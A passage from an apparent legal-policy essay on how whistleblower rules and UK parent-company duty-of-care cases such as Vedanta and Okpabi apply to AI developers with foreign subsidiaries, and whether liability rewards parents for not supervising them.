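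The EU's Whistleblower Directive, as implemented in Irish law, protects staff in Dublin. Kodama and Chen explain that from August 2026 it covers employees who report breaches of the AI Act, provided their contracts are under EU law. Two people who worked on the same evaluation and found the same fault could therefore have different rights because one worked in Dublin and the other in London.

### One reporting channel or several

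The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. Many multinationals had a single hotline at headquarters and thought it should be enough for the whole group. In letters written in 2021, European Commission officials replied that every subsidiary with 50 or more workers needs its own channel, although the group may keep a central one as well. Subsidiaries with up to 249 workers can share resources, including the parent's investigators. Germany nevertheless passed a law that lets one company in a group run the channel for another.

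This could soon matter to OpenAI as it expands in Dublin. If one Irish company employs all the staff there, that company will become too large for the exception for smaller companies.

The Commission's view has practical advantages. A local channel is easier to find, works in local hours and is run by people who know the country's employment law. They may also notice if someone who made a report is suddenly given worse projects. But local managers may want to suppress the report, as at Alcoa's plant in Mexico, and a small office may have nobody who understands the incident. A company can sensibly keep both a local and a central channel and let the person reporting choose, as long as different people receive the reports from each.

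### When a parent owes a duty of care

A developer that complies with every reporting rule can still be sued by people its model has injured. Two UK Supreme Court decisions explain when a parent company may be liable for harm connected with a subsidiary's work.

In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers sued a Zambian mining company and its British parent, Vedanta, alleging that the company's copper mine had poisoned their water. The court let the claim against Vedanta go ahead. It held that owning a subsidiary gives a parent the opportunity to control its operations but no duty to do so. Whether the parent owes a duty of care to the people affected depends on how far it used that opportunity to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise" the management of the relevant work. A parent that breaches this duty is liable for its own carelessness, so the court doesn't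 have to ignore the legal separation between the companies.

Vedanta had published material taking responsibility for environmental standards across the group. The court thought a parent might take on a duty by enforcing group-wide rules through training and supervision, or by telling the public that it supervised its subsidiaries when it didn't.

In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), more than 40,000 people in the Niger Delta blamed a Nigerian subsidiary of Shell for oil pollution. Two lower courts stopped their claim against the parent company, but the Supreme Court let it continue, partly because those courts had judged the facts before seeing the internal documents that would show who managed what. It also held that group-wide policies may create a duty. Control of the subsidiary is only a starting point for deciding whether the parent has a duty, because a subsidiary can keep its formal powers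 while people from the parent manage part of its work.

Both decisions were about whether the claims could go to trial, so neither found the parent liable. In an earlier case, *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal did hold a parent company liable to a subsidiary's employee who had developed asbestosis, largely because the parent knew more about the danger and had involved itself in health and safety at its subsidiaries.

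An AI company that follows the advice in earlier sections would quite likely owe such a duty. Its reviewers in San Francisco can refuse a training run in London, its software enforces the rules there, and engineers in the two offices may share a manager. These arrangements are good for safety, but they are also evidence that the parent supervises the work.

These cases are an imperfect guide to a Californian developer with a London subsidiary, because Vedanta and Shell were British parents with foreign subsidiaries. An injured person could sue the London subsidiary in England fairly easily but would normally need the court's permission to sue the Californian parent there too. The law of the country where the harm happened might also apply. English negligence law offers much less help to people who lose only money, as many victims of a cyberattack would. But an AI developer's parent company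 has often trained the base model itself, and a claimant could then sue it for its own work without relying on these cases.

### Does this reward parents for staying away?

If supervision can make a parent liable, a cautious lawyer might advise it to supervise less. The parent could send its foreign office a short policy, leave the details to local directors and avoid learning too much. That distance can be useful in court, as when Union Carbide argued after Bhopal that its Indian subsidiary had run the plant by itself.

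There is some evidence for the worry. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied industrial pollution after the *Bestfoods* decision, which made it harder to sue some parent companies over the cleanup of their subsidiaries' sites. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in reducing pollution. The study doesn't show that parents deliberately withdrew their supervisors, and its findings about factories may not apply to research offices. But it does suggest that parents' legal exposure affects what their subsidiaries spend on safety.

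Staying out of a subsidiary's affairs may not protect a parent that has publicly promised to supervise it, because under *Vedanta* the promise may create a duty even if the parent does nothing to keep it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for their frontier models, including how they make sure that staff follow it. A developer that publishes this framework and then ignores its London office could be in a worse position than one that supervises badly, because it also risks a penalty for breaking its own framework.

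Supervising a subsidiary can also help the parent defend itself in court. A duty of care requires reasonable care, not perfect results, and the parent can use records of its reviews, refusals and repairs as evidence of that care. An AI developer would also struggle to argue that it keeps its distance from a captive centre that uses its unreleased models and computers. It would have to give up control of its most valuable property to make that argument convincing.

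The case for holding a developer legally responsible is weaker when it buys a foreign laboratory and leaves it alone, with its own models, computers and name. The parent may have made no promises about the laboratory, and SB 53 may not cover it if its models stay below the law's threshold. A law could deal with this by making parents responsible for what they have the power to control, whether or not they use that power. France has gone part of the way with a 2017 law that requires its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm to people and the environment, including harm from the subsidiaries they control. That law doesn't apply to a parent in California. Under the broader rule, a parent could be liable for a fault that careful supervision would have missed, but it would no longer gain a legal advantage by leaving a subsidiary unsupervised.
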